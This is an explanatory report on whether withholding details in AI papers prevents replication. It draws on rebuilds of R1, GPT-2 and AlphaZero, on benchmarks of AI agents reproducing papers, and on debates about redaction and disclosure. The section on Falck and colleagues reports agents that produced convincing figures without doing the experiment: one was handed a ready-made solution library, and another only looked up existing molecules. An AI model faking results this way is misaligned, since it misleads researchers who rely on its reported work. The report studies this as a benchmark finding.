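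DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025 with the trained weights and an outline of the method, but without the training data or code. Hugging Face soon started a project, Open-R1, to rebuild the missing parts. Because the weights were public, outsiders could also use R1 to generate solutions and train a smaller model to imitate them. That produces a useful model but doesn't show how to create R1's abilities from scratch.

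The best-documented attempt at the harder task came from ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March 2025, two months after R1. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to match one DeepSeek experiment. DeepSeek had applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a public model with 32 billion parameters, and reached 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. Yu and colleagues could start from the same model, so any gap had to come from the training, the data or the test.

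Their first attempt used plain GRPO, the published algorithm, and scored 30%. They then added five changes, one on top of another:

| Version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 | 8 |

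The result, which they named DAPO, beat DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps. Steps are an imperfect measure of computation, because the last change makes the model write more answers per step, but the team found that the change did not lengthen training much overall.

Each change fixes a specific fault, and two of them deal with answers that are too long. The original program cut these answers off and marked them wrong, which punished sound reasoning that had run out of space. Yu and colleagues first excluded such answers from training. They then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

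Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, and left the lower one at 0.2, because the model's answers to a question had become nearly identical. GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the rule stops rewarding further increases, while a token at 90% has no effective limit, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The rule therefore favours what the model already tends to write.

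Plain GRPO also gives every answer the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point, but the team found that training became more stable.

The largest gain came from the choice of questions. If the model's 16 answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens with more and more questions as the model improves. The final version discards these questions and draws new ones until the batch is full.

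The individual gains are less certain than the total. Each gain depends on the order in which the team added the changes. The table also has only one score for each version and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so a gain of one or two points could be due to chance. The 20-point difference between the first and last versions is much less likely to be.

Yu and colleagues at ByteDance suspect that DeepSeek's paper left out critical training details. Their experiment makes this plausible but does not prove it, because DeepSeek may have reached 47% with other fixes or better data. Yu and colleagues built their own set of 17,000 problems and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number, which the scoring program could check reliably. They also cite seven papers to show that others had struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, but at least two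 of those date from 2024, before R1 appeared.

The DAPO team closed the gap by tracking the length of the answers, the reward and the variety of the model's choices during training, and using these measurements to work out what was going wrong. The missing steps were not in any list of hyperparameters, yet this experienced team found adequate substitutes within two months. The substitutes need not match the original steps. Liu and colleagues later beat DAPO on smaller models with just two techniques.

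Most of the small models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested had gained little from reinforcement learning, so rebuilding R1's training was not easy for everyone.

### Safety secrets and commercial secrets

GPT-2 is the only case in which the laboratory clearly withheld its materials for safety reasons. OpenAI kept details of o1 secret at least partly for commercial reasons, since it listed competitive advantage in the announcement among its reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. Those who rebuilt AlphaZero, Chinchilla's analysis and R1 do not report why the original laboratories withheld code or data. Pascutto only noted the irony that Google's TensorFlow team, Facebook and Tencent had all released Go programs while DeepMind had not.

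Who must be kept from rebuilding a result depends on why its details were withheld. A company's rivals, such as the ByteDance team, employ specialists and own large computing clusters. OpenAI was also worried about people with much less skill. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found that the people who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding. Missing details that delayed two students by a few months might have stopped these people altogether, at least until somebody published a finished model.

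Safety concerns can also persuade people who rebuild a result to withhold it themselves. Leahy planned to release his model on 1 July 2019 unless someone convinced him not to, and changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face also kept some of its language models private. Gokaslan and Cohen heard the same concerns and published anyway, partly to show how easy replication was. Such restraint works only if everyone who rebuilds the result agrees to it. Rivals won't help keep a commercial secret in this way, because they benefit from using what they find.

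By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it had acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without its help. Other organisations had already released larger models.

### The attempts that nobody reports

These cases make rebuilding look easier than it is, because people seldom write about an attempt that failed. A student who spends three months on a model that never works has little to publish, and a company has no reason to tell its competitors what it could not do. Leahy's shortfall is known only because he announced a success and then let OpenAI check it.

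If ten groups try to rebuild a result and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The public would then probably see a successful rebuild and might conclude that the missing details hardly mattered, even though they stopped most of the groups that tried.

Fame adds to the bias, because GPT-2, AlphaZero and R1 attracted unusual effort and resources, including free chips from Google, a Facebook cluster and hundreds of volunteers. An ordinary paper with the same gaps might attract nobody, so its details could stay unknown even if they were easy to work out.

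Secret successes distort the record in the opposite direction. Solaiman and colleagues had been in touch with researchers who had built models similar to GPT-2, and knew that several governments had experimented with language models. They also warned that the activities of well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones, are hard to observe. The first public rebuild therefore gives only an upper limit on how long outsiders needed, because someone may have succeeded earlier without telling anyone.

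Whether the bias matters depends on what withholding the details is meant to prevent. Estimating the chance that a particular group will succeed requires a count of failed attempts, which nobody has made. But if a single public release is enough to do the damage, the failed attempts are little reassurance. Gokaslan and Cohen released their model and dataset, Pascutto put his networks in the public domain, and Yu and colleagues published their code and data, so nobody else had to fill in the same gaps.

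## Can AI agents now fill in what papers leave out?

The people who rebuilt GPT-2, AlphaZero and R1 had to guess missing details, test their guesses and find their own bugs. AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line and a web browser, to work towards a goal in many steps without a person directing each one. If agents can fill in missing details with little effort, the failure rates of human replicators overstate the protection that omissions give today.

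Agents improve so quickly that a score can be out of date within months. The older experiments in this section are still useful for comparing conditions, such as whether the same agent has the original code.

### What each step can recover

An agent rebuilds a paper much as a person does. It reads the paper, plans the experiments, writes the code, runs it, compares the results with the published ones, and revises the code until the results match or the budget runs out. Each step can close some gaps and not others:

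| Step | Gaps it can close | Gaps it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Details in appendices, cited papers and public code for similar methods | Details that nobody published |
| Plan | Which experiments to run, and at what scale | Data or hardware that the agent can't get |
| Write code | Choices with a common default | Choices where the authors departed from the default |
| Run | Faults that stop the program, such as library conflicts | Wrong settings that cause no error |
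| Compare | Mistakes that change the score | Mistakes that leave it unchanged |
| Revise | Settings with a familiar range | Steps that the agent has no reason to suspect |

The residual network paper doesn't specify what fills the border around each image, but an agent could try the usual options and keep whichever works best. A step that a paper doesn't mention at all is harder for both agents and people to recover, unless researchers have already catalogued it, as they have for PPO.

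Agents can also misread papers. In *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the hypotheses, experiments, results and conclusions from 20 AI studies, then asked each study's first author to correct the output. In 15 of the 20, the model captured every hypothesis and experiment at least roughly. From one study with nine hypotheses, it extracted seven. It did worse on specifics, getting the metrics wrong in 15 of 32 experiments and missing or misreporting about 70% of the individual results. An agent with the wrong metric or target number could use up its resources trying to fix a program that already works.

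Snelleman and colleagues did not rebuild any of the studies. They mainly object that each benchmark for agents defines success in its own way, which makes the scores hard to compare. They propose measuring how many of a study's hypotheses an agent's new results support.

### Rerunning code and writing it from scratch

Agents have become good at rerunning a paper's existing code. In *CORE-Bench*, an agent receives a paper's code and data and must install and run the program, then answer questions about the results. When Princeton researchers introduced the test in 2024, the best agent got about 20% of the tasks right. In December 2025 the team announced, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%.

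The model accounts for only part of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The last 17 points came from corrections to the grading. The team accepted answers to eight tasks that its automatic grader had wrongly rejected. It also dropped one task because the dataset was no longer online, which would have been an obstacle in an ordinary rerun. The team had also excluded programs that took more than 45 minutes to run.

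We can learn little about missing details from these reruns, because the code contains most of what the paper omits. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder task of writing the code from scratch. Agents were given 20 papers from ICML 2024 and barred from using the original code. Each paper has a rubric, a tree of weighted requirements written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, which cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran and whether the results match. Agents get partial credit for each paper, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that an agent replicated 30% of the papers. For example, an agent that completes half of a branch worth 60% of the marks and none of a branch worth 40% scores 30%.

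The best agent in the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% with a scaffold that stopped it from finishing early. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who held or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

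Later models have scored much higher. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* leaderboard lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This may not be comparable with the 21.0%, because Moonshot may have used a cheaper variant of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. o1 had already scored 43.4% on that variant, so the improvement could be about 20 points rather than about 40.

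PaperBench is also weaker evidence about missing details than its difficulty suggests. Starace and colleagues asked the original authors to clarify unclear points in their papers, and gave the clarifications to the agents. The agents were therefore like replicators whose questions the authors had answered, and Raff found that getting such answers was the best predictor of success. A high score shows that an agent can turn a fairly complete description into working experiments.

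### When agents get less to work with

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) came closer to testing redaction directly. It used a public contest in which people train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. By May 2025, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three and published the code for each new record. Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next, for 19 pairs of records. They varied what they told the agents about the change: nothing, pseudocode, a description in words, a short paper, or a combination of these.

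The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the old record was ten minutes, the new one is eight and the agent's program takes nine, the agent has recovered 50%. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With hints, the averages over the five search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried were:

| Information about the change | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
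|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Description | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Short paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and description | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini about twice as much as a description in words. Raff found no such advantage for papers with pseudocode, but pseudocode in papers is often loose, while the pseudocode in this test described the exact change to the program. More text did not reliably help. Adding the description to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's average from 41% to 33%, while DeepSeek-R1 did best when given everything. Some of these differences probably reflect how well early-2025 models handled long instructions, so they are a poor guide to which details an author could safely publish now.

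All these agents started from a working program for the previous record. In a further experiment, o3-mini was given all three kinds of hint but had to build on its own earlier attempts. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the contestants' code. Good starting code therefore made a large difference even when the agent had a full description of the change, much as it had for the students who rebuilt GPT-2.

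*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, 2025) removed code instead of text. Agents received a paper, its program with one to five important functions missing, and the command that runs the experiment. They had to write the missing functions and reproduce the published result. Success fell rapidly as more functions were removed. Agents that could run and debug their code did better than those that followed a fixed procedure, and agents succeeded much more often with five attempts than with one.

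A rapid fall is expected if errors accumulate. An agent that gets each function right 80% of the time will get five independent functions right only 33% of the time. Agents had the same problem in *EXP-Bench* (2025), a set of 461 tasks from 51 AI papers. They scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects such as the design or the code, but completed only 0.5% of the experiments. Removing several details can therefore hinder replication much more than removing one, at least for agents that often make mistakes. The advantage shrinks as agents improve, since an agent that gets each function right 98% of the time will get all five right 90% of the time.

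A more recent comparison comes from psychology. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* uses 16 papers published in 2025 whose results the journal's own checkers had already reproduced. Each agent tried to recompute the published numbers, first from the text and data alone and then with the authors' code as well. A group of related numbers counted as reproduced only if every number in it matched:

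| Agent | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 70% |

The agents thus did about 31 percentage points worse on average without the code. Under a stricter rule for rounding, the difference falls to about 26. The results are preliminary, with one attempt per condition. The agents could also see the published numbers in the papers, although the rules forbade adjusting the analysis to fit them. Statistical analyses also avoid some difficulties of machine learning, such as long training runs. But the papers and agents were the same in both conditions, which makes this a cleaner test of missing code than Gundersen and colleagues' comparison between different papers.

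Without the code, the agents still matched 56% to 60% of the individual numbers. Someone who needs one particular result could therefore succeed more often than the table suggests. Success varied between papers from 30% to 87% over both agents and conditions.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents even less information. They received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. This tested research, not replication, since the agents had no result to match, and two papers are a very small sample. Still, it suggests that withholding the central idea is a much greater obstacle than withholding the code that implements it.

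### Three sources of missing details

When a paper omits a detail, an agent can look for it elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system called PaperRepro around this idea. They adapt three kinds of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins:

- **Relational:** details that authors omit because they expect readers to know earlier work. An agent can find these in the code of related papers.
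- **Somatic:** practical know-how that people gain by doing the work. An agent gets a substitute for it by running the program and studying the errors, logs and scores.
- **Collective:** the shared habits of a field, such as usual ways of preparing data. An agent can infer these by reproducing many similar papers and noting what keeps working.

The definitions classify a detail by what the agent needs to determine it. A detail is relational if the agent can't determine it from the paper alone but can with the related papers and their code. It is somatic if the agent also has to run the program, and collective if the agent needs experience of the wider field as well. A detail that remains unknown after all of this is not tacit knowledge under these definitions, and PaperRepro cannot recover it.

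For example, the recommender method PGL needs a step that links similar items. PaperRepro found code for this step in two related methods. FREEDOM computes the links once, while LATTICE updates them during training. PaperRepro gives each candidate a relevance score and adds 0.15 if the code can be reused unchanged. FREEDOM got 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 and LATTICE got 0.37, so PaperRepro chose fixed links, as PGL's official program does.

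Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommender systems, time series and graph learning. They measured the gap between the scores of PaperRepro's program and the official one, as a share of the larger score. If the official program scores 0.80 and the new one 0.72, the gap is 10%. The average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best earlier system, AutoReproduce, and 66% for OpenHands, a general coding agent. All the systems used Claude Opus 4.5.

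An average gap of 10% could come from every program falling 10% short, or from nine in ten matching exactly and one in ten failing to run, because a program that fails to run counts as a gap of 100%. Across the ten types of task, the gap ranged from 3% for long-term forecasting to 25% for anomaly detection. It was below 10% for seven of them, which would be good enough for many practical uses.

The researchers then removed one part of PaperRepro at a time:

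| Part removed | Gap, recommender systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Analysis of related papers' code (relational) | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Lessons from reproducing similar papers (collective) | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Selection of relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Running and revising the program (somatic) | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the program mattered most, but it lets the agent fix its own bugs as well as recover missing details. If four in ten programs crashed, each counting as a 100% gap, and the rest missed by 16%, the average gap would already be about 50%. The table therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from recovering missing details. Selecting relevant papers mattered more than analysing their code, probably because the system also uses the selection to decide which of its general lessons apply.

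During revision, the agent can see how far its results are from the published ones, and it keeps working until they are close enough. Human replicators use published scores in the same way, so this is a legitimate advantage, but a small gap doesn't prove that the agent found the original method. Human experts who compared the programs with the papers rated PaperRepro's 8.5 out of 10 for faithfulness and completeness, against 6.2 for AutoReproduce's, so PaperRepro probably wasn't just tuning its programs to match the published scores.

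PaperRepro also relied heavily on related papers, from which it took or adapted about 72% of its first drafts for recommender systems and about 78% for time series. New methods in these crowded fields often resemble old ones. PaperRepro would have much less to reuse for a method not closely related to any public one, so an author who wanted to withhold something would get more protection from omitting what is new than from omitting what is standard in the field.

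### Without a published result to aim at

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate results figures removed from 100 well-known papers. In each of the 310 tasks, one figure was missing, and the agent had the rest of the paper, internet access, one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor. A language model with access to the original figure graded both the experiment and the recreated figure.

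Agents sometimes produced a plausible figure without doing the experiment. For example, one figure in the Voyager paper tests whether the skills an agent learns in the game Minecraft help it with new tasks. Claude's best attempt gave the Minecraft agent a ready-made library containing the solutions. In another task, GPT-5.5 had to search for new molecules, but its program could only look up existing ones in the dataset. These examples show that a convincing graph is weak evidence that an agent has recovered the method. They don't show how often this happens, because Falck and colleagues chose them as cases where their own agent had done much better.

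Falck and colleagues' own agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters that uses GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks. On the 68 held-out tasks, which came from papers applying AI to other sciences, it scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. Automatically revising GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds barely helped. Training therefore seems able to improve how well agents fill in missing details, and Falck and colleagues estimate that three leading conferences could supply 36,000 such tasks a year for training.

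The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same kind of automatic grader supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. When human experts ranked some of the attempts, their rankings correlated only weakly with the grader's (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the correlation between two humans was only slightly higher (0.30), and the researchers had picked tasks on which two automatic graders disagreed.

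### Inference or memory?

A language model may have seen a paper's code during training, so it could seem to infer a missing detail that it had memorized. It would then do worse on a new paper whose code nobody has released.

Starace and colleagues blocked the websites with the authors' code, and gave a zero to the ten of 646 runs that used blocked material anyway. A model could still have learned the code in training, but they thought the papers were too recent for the models of early 2025 to have done so. That reasoning doesn't hold for newer models, so there is more reason to be cautious about high PaperBench scores now than there was about the early ones.

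Memory of the records can't have helped the agents much in the speedrunning tests, since they did poorly even on records they might have seen in training. Zhao and colleagues also tested a record that relied on FlexAttention, a software component released in August 2024, possibly after the training data of two of the models ended. Giving the models its documentation did not help. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 7% of the speed-up with the documentation and 9% without it, while o3-mini recovered 6% with it and 10% without it.

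Falck and colleagues found that every agent did worse on newer papers. They suggest that models have read less about these papers, and that newer experiments need more computing power and are harder to scale down. Their data doesn't separate the two explanations. They also argue that what models remember from training matters less in their tests, because nobody recorded the process that produced the original figures, and few of the original experiments would fit into an hour on part of one processor. Their argument is reasonable for the process as a whole, but remembering a learning rate or data split could still help an agent.

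Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro only on recent papers, to reduce the chance that it remembered the answers. Its 10% gap is therefore better evidence that it inferred missing details than a similar score on famous older papers would be. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* ruled out memory of the answer by using two unpublished papers, but it gave the agents no method to rebuild. A direct test of redaction would have agents replicate unpublished papers from which the authors had removed chosen details.

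An agent's memory of other public code doesn't inflate its test score, because anyone replicating a redacted paper can use everything the field has published before. Memory inflates the score only if it includes the particular details the test is supposed to hide.

### Long training runs and private data

Agents have made reading papers and writing code cheap. A 12-hour attempt at a PaperBench paper with o1 cost about $400 in model fees, and a Claude attempt at one of the psychology tasks cost two or three dollars. But an agent that has to train a model needs the same processors as a human, and a wrong guess wastes just as much computing.

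If an experiment takes an hour, an agent can test 20 values of a missing setting in less than a day. The final training run of ELF OpenGo took 16 days, so testing 20 values in full runs, one after another, would take 320 days. Agents can shorten this with small trial runs, as Tian and colleagues did to choose their search constant. Small trials work less well for details that matter mainly in larger models, such as the difference between TensorFlow's and PyTorch's versions of Adam.

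The benchmarks mostly avoid long runs. Starace and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for the final check of each PaperBench submission, but the agents' programs ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. Falck and colleagues tried eight experiments at full scale, with up to eight hours and eight modern graphics processors, and Faraday scored higher than Claude on five of them. This result is only a first indication, because it rests on one attempt per task and a grader that nobody had checked at this scale. Eight hours is also far less time than a leading laboratory takes to train a large model.

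Private data is a harder limit, because an agent can't deduce the contents of a medical scan or a company's user records from a description. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, a test on biomedical research, the best agent reproduced 20 of 33 papers, and papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high as restricted ones. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and code, but an agent can write new code, whereas it can at best find or generate a substitute for missing data. A substitute may be enough to build a similar model, as it was for the Brown students who reconstructed GPT-2's training text, but it can't confirm the accuracy a paper reports on its private data.

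## What does this evidence imply for withholding details on purpose?

Private data and long training runs hold up an AI agent much as they hold up a person, while a missing learning rate may cost either of them only an afternoon. An author who wants to withhold something therefore has to think about how readers would get each detail back. The usual labels don't help much with this, because "data preparation" covers both steps that everyone in a field takes for granted and steps that nobody else would think of. It is more useful to sort details by how readers recover them:

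| Means of recovery | Typical details | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Learning rate, network size, scale of the rewards | Many training runs, and a way to recognise a good one |
| Trying again | Random seed | A few more runs |
| The field's habits | Standard image crops, common scoring programs, library defaults | Experience, or public code for similar work |
| Invention | A missing step in the algorithm | Someone who thinks of it |
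| Access | Private data, a large cluster, the authors' answers | Money, permission or a substitute |

Withholding a seed or a standard cropping rule therefore does almost nothing to stop readers from getting the method to work, and withholding a test set mostly prevents people from checking the reported score.

How hard a missing detail is to recover can also change over time and with the size of the model. Anyone replicating PPO almost had to reinvent its unusual way of rescaling rewards until researchers published lists of such steps, and now anyone can copy it. A learning rate is easy to find for a small network, but if training occupies a large cluster for a month, only someone with such a cluster can search for it.

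### What a search costs

Suppose a reader knows the method but not its settings, and 5% of the combinations they would consider work well. If the reader picks combinations at random, each trial fails with probability 0.95. The chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of combinations that work. With p = 0.05, the chance passes 50% after 14 trials and 95% after 59.

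The formula does not depend on the number of settings, so a reader missing two settings and a reader missing eight both need 59 trials, as long as 5% of the combinations work in each case. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio explained in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012) why random trials usually beat a grid. Often only a few settings matter, and a grid keeps repeating the same values of those. An eight-by-eight grid over the learning rate and an unimportant setting takes 64 runs but tests only eight learning rates, whereas 64 random trials test 64.

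The cost depends on how small the working region is and on the price of each trial. In this table, a cheap trial costs $2, and an expensive one costs $3,000, about the price of the long summarisation run in Hugging Face's rebuild of RLHF:

| Share that works | Trials for a 95% chance | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | $28 | $42,000 |
| 5% | 59 | $118 | $177,000 |
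| 1% | 299 | $598 | $897,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $5,990 | $9.0 million |

Withholding more settings usually reduces the share of combinations that work. If a paper omits ten settings, and each works over half the range that a reader would try, about one combination in a thousand works, and the search takes 3,067 trials. If a public library supplies good defaults for seven of them, the search takes only 23. This assumes that the settings don't affect each other, but they often do. For example, a network size that fails at one learning rate can work at another.

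If even a correct combination succeeds in only one run out of three, as happened to Rahtz, the chance that a trial succeeds falls from 5% to 1.7%, and the number of trials needed rises from 59 to 179. Shorter trials would reduce the cost of the search. If a reader can spot a promising combination after a tenth of a full run, 59 short trials and one full run cost as much as 6.9 full runs, or about $21,000 instead of $177,000.

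Running more trials doesn't help if the program lacks a step that the method needs, because every combination of settings then fails and p is zero. The reader also can't easily tell that a step is missing. If 59 trials all fail, p might be zero, but it might also be 1%, in which case 59 failures in a row would occur 55% of the time.

A reader can find a missing step by trial and error if it is among the steps they know to try. Suppose a reader has ten candidate steps, switches each on or off at random, and needs one of them to be on, while the other nine make no difference. Half of all combinations then include the right step, so the share of trials that work falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the search takes 119 trials, only about twice as many as before. Withholding a step therefore gives a lot of protection if the step is new, but very little if other papers have described it.

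### How a redaction differs from an omission

Most of the evidence on missing details comes from papers whose authors wanted readers to understand them. Authors who don't want that can make replication harder than it was in those studies. They can withhold the detail that is hardest to reconstruct, and leave it out of the appendix and figures as well as the main text. DeepMind left the data behind its scaling law out of the Chinchilla paper, but outsiders recovered it from a plot. Authors can also refuse to answer questions, which matters because Raff succeeded far more often when authors replied.

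To block replication by withholding a detail, an author has to know which detail matters most, and researchers are often wrong about this. For example, if the PPO team had withheld the clipping formula to protect the method, they would still have published the seemingly minor details that turned out to matter more. DeepMind's researchers also misjudged why their scaling law differed from OpenAI's.

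People who want to misuse a method can also settle for a weaker version than a replication study would accept, such as PPO without its nine details. Withholding details gives more protection if the misuse needs top performance, for instance to beat a detector that the defender keeps improving.

Readers of even a heavily redacted paper learn that the goal can be reached, which gives them reason to keep trying for longer. Suppose a team has run 59 trials without success, and 5% of settings would work if the method works at all. If the team initially gave the method a 50% chance of working, it should now give it about a 5% chance, and it would probably stop. If it was initially 99% sure because a trusted laboratory had published the result, it should still be 83% sure, and it would look for a mistake in its own program. ByteDance's researchers were in this second position after their disappointing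 first attempt to match DeepSeek, because they knew that the same public model could do better.

Several teams working in parallel also tend to replicate a paper sooner than one person working alone, as Raff did. If one team needs a year on average, with the same chance of finishing every month, six equally good teams working independently will produce a first success after two months on average. Experience may help less than additional teams. Raff presumably got better at the work, but his success had no clear relationship with the year in which he first tried a paper (p = 0.674). However, he also had less time to finish the papers he started later.

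Agents can make extra attempts with little effort, so a redaction that would have delayed a student for months may now delay an agent for days. But copies of one model tend to try the same fixes and miss the same steps, so a hundred copies are less useful than a hundred independent teams.

The evidence suggests that withholding details delays replication. The delay is short for specialists with plenty of computing power if they can find the missing details by trial and error. It could be long for people who lack the skill to notice that something is missing. Estimates of the delay from deliberately withholding a new step are mostly guesswork, because hardly anyone has studied such a case.

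### Who gains from disclosure

A delay is worthwhile only if it hinders attackers more than it hinders everyone else. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) lists the factors that decide this. For attackers, they are whether they would have discovered the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, they are whether a good defence exists, whether publication would bring in more people to look for one, and how much it costs to deploy the defence everywhere.

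Publication makes a difference only to attackers with a moderate amount of skill, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". People with very little skill can't use even a complete paper, and people with a great deal don't need it. Redaction shrinks the middle group by raising the skill needed to use a paper, while agents enlarge it again by lowering the skill needed.

Computer security researchers have long published the flaws they find, and AI researchers have often borrowed their arguments for doing so. Publishing makes sense for software because the maker can usually write a fix and send it to users within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume the same balance of benefit and harm. If a paper makes it easier to produce convincing false news, for example, there is no similar fix to send to the public.

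Their framework gives no numbers, so two people can accept it and still disagree about a particular paper, but it does identify what they disagree about. Someone who favours publication usually thinks that attackers would soon find the result anyway or that defenders can act on it. Evidence from rebuilds is relevant to the claim about attackers.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, focused on procedure instead. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should describe the possible harms of their work in their papers and make such discussion normal. Research leaders should review risks earlier in a project and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should address possible harms in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that look risky.

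None of the six specifies which details to leave out, so a team that follows them all still has to judge whether omitting a step would stop anyone. Redaction comes too late once a draft has gone to reviewers and colleagues, or once its authors have given a talk about it. This time limit is the reply to the objection that a paragraph about possible harms does nothing to prevent them.

### The bird flu papers

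In 2011, two groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus they had made. These versions spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. That December, an expert board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

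The plan needed a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, but nobody set one up in time. It would have had to work across many countries, with someone to decide who qualified and a way to stop recipients from passing the details on. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization preferred full publication after a delay. The US board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full, one in May and the other in June.

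The journals never published redacted versions, so we can't tell from this case whether missing details would have stopped anyone from repeating the work. The case is better evidence of the practical difficulties of withholding details. Fouchier had already talked about the results at a conference in September 2011, and copies of the manuscripts had circulated. The most dangerous details were also one of the main reasons to publish the papers, because people who monitor the virus in birds wanted to know which genetic changes to look for.

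Some of this would be easier for a machine learning laboratory, which can let outsiders query a model on its own servers without giving them the training recipe, and can cut off anyone who abuses the access. The rest would be harder, because a program or a file of weights is easy to copy and anyone who has it can use it, while a flu paper is useful only to someone with a suitable laboratory and trained staff.

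### Know-how that no paper contains

Sociologists have studied how much of a technique goes unpublished even when nobody is hiding anything. Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that no laboratory had succeeded from written sources alone. All the successful builders had been in personal contact with someone who had a working laser, and even that did not guarantee success. Collins later described a Russian measurement of sapphire crystal quality that Western groups failed to match for about 20 years, until the two sides visited each other's laboratories.

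In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to weapons. Drawing on interviews with designers, they argued that nuclear weapon design relied on judgement that people passed on in person. They argued that if the designers retired without training successors, the ability could partly disappear, and later generations would have to reinvent it even if they had the documents. They also noted that other countries took years to build a first weapon despite knowing a considerable amount about the American one. But those countries also had to produce the nuclear material, which is a problem of access more than of know-how, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from missing know-how.

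Without help from the authors, Raff rebuilt more than half of the papers he attempted, which suggests that machine learning does not depend on tacit knowledge to the same degree. If it did, redaction would hardly be necessary, since attempts to replicate complete papers would fail too.

The difference probably comes from the equipment. Collins's laser builders could not simply copy a working laser, and after a failed attempt they had to take the apparatus apart. A machine learning experiment is mostly a program, so someone with the code has nearly everything a visit to the laboratory would have provided. Even without the code, a researcher can test dozens of guesses overnight if the model is small. Very large training runs are more like building a laser, because few people have experience with them and each failure is expensive. Others may learn more about these runs from an engineer who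 changes jobs than from a published paper.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

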